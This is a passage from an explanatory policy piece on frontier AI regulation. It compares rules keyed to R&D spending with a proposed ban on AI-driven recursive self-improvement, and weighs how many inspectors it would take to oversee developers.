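*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes directing frontier AI rules at the companies that develop the most powerful models instead of at individual models. The law could identify these companies by their spending on AI research and development, for example. Their duties could then cover everything they do with AI, including internal use, whether or not a particular model exceeded a limit.

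California's revenue test is already a step in this direction, though it applies alongside a compute threshold. Spending is a better measure than revenue for a company that does a lot of research but sells little. A spending test should also keep working if frontier developers automate their research, because a developer that replaces researchers with AI still has to pay for chips.

It would be less useful for catching up with smaller developers. If the legal limit were $1 billion a year and research became a hundred times as efficient, a company could do with $10 million what had once taken $1 billion. Lowering the limit to cover that company would also cover many harmless ones, a problem that compute thresholds also have.

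A ban on recursive self-improvement would apply to the practice at companies of any size. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill to ban superintelligent AI. According to the magazine Reason, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

Deciding how much automation to prohibit would be difficult. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, so a ban on any use of AI to build better AI would outlaw how the industry works now. A ban on only complete automation would permit too much, because under Amdahl's law a company that automated 99% of its research could still become up to a hundred times as fast. Legislators would probably have to limit the pace of research or require a certain amount of human control, both of which are hard to measure.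 A national ban would also leave foreign developers free to continue unless their governments agreed to a similar one.

None of these rules depends on a fixed amount of training compute, but each still relies on at least one of the other anchors.

| Rule | What officials have to observe | Anchor it still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger based on pace or automation | Progress and working practices inside each developer | Few frontier developers |
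| Conditional pacing | How developers divide their chips and staff | Few frontier developers and scarce chips |
| Company-based regulation | Research spending | Few developers, because frontier research is expensive |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement | How AI is used in research, including secret projects | Scarce chips and a concentrated supply chain |

The number of developers matters because close inspection takes a lot of skilled work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. At that intensity, watching five developers all year would take about a dozen people, and watching a hundred would take about 250. Once a model that can do AI research is available with open weights, officials might not even know which organisations to inspect.
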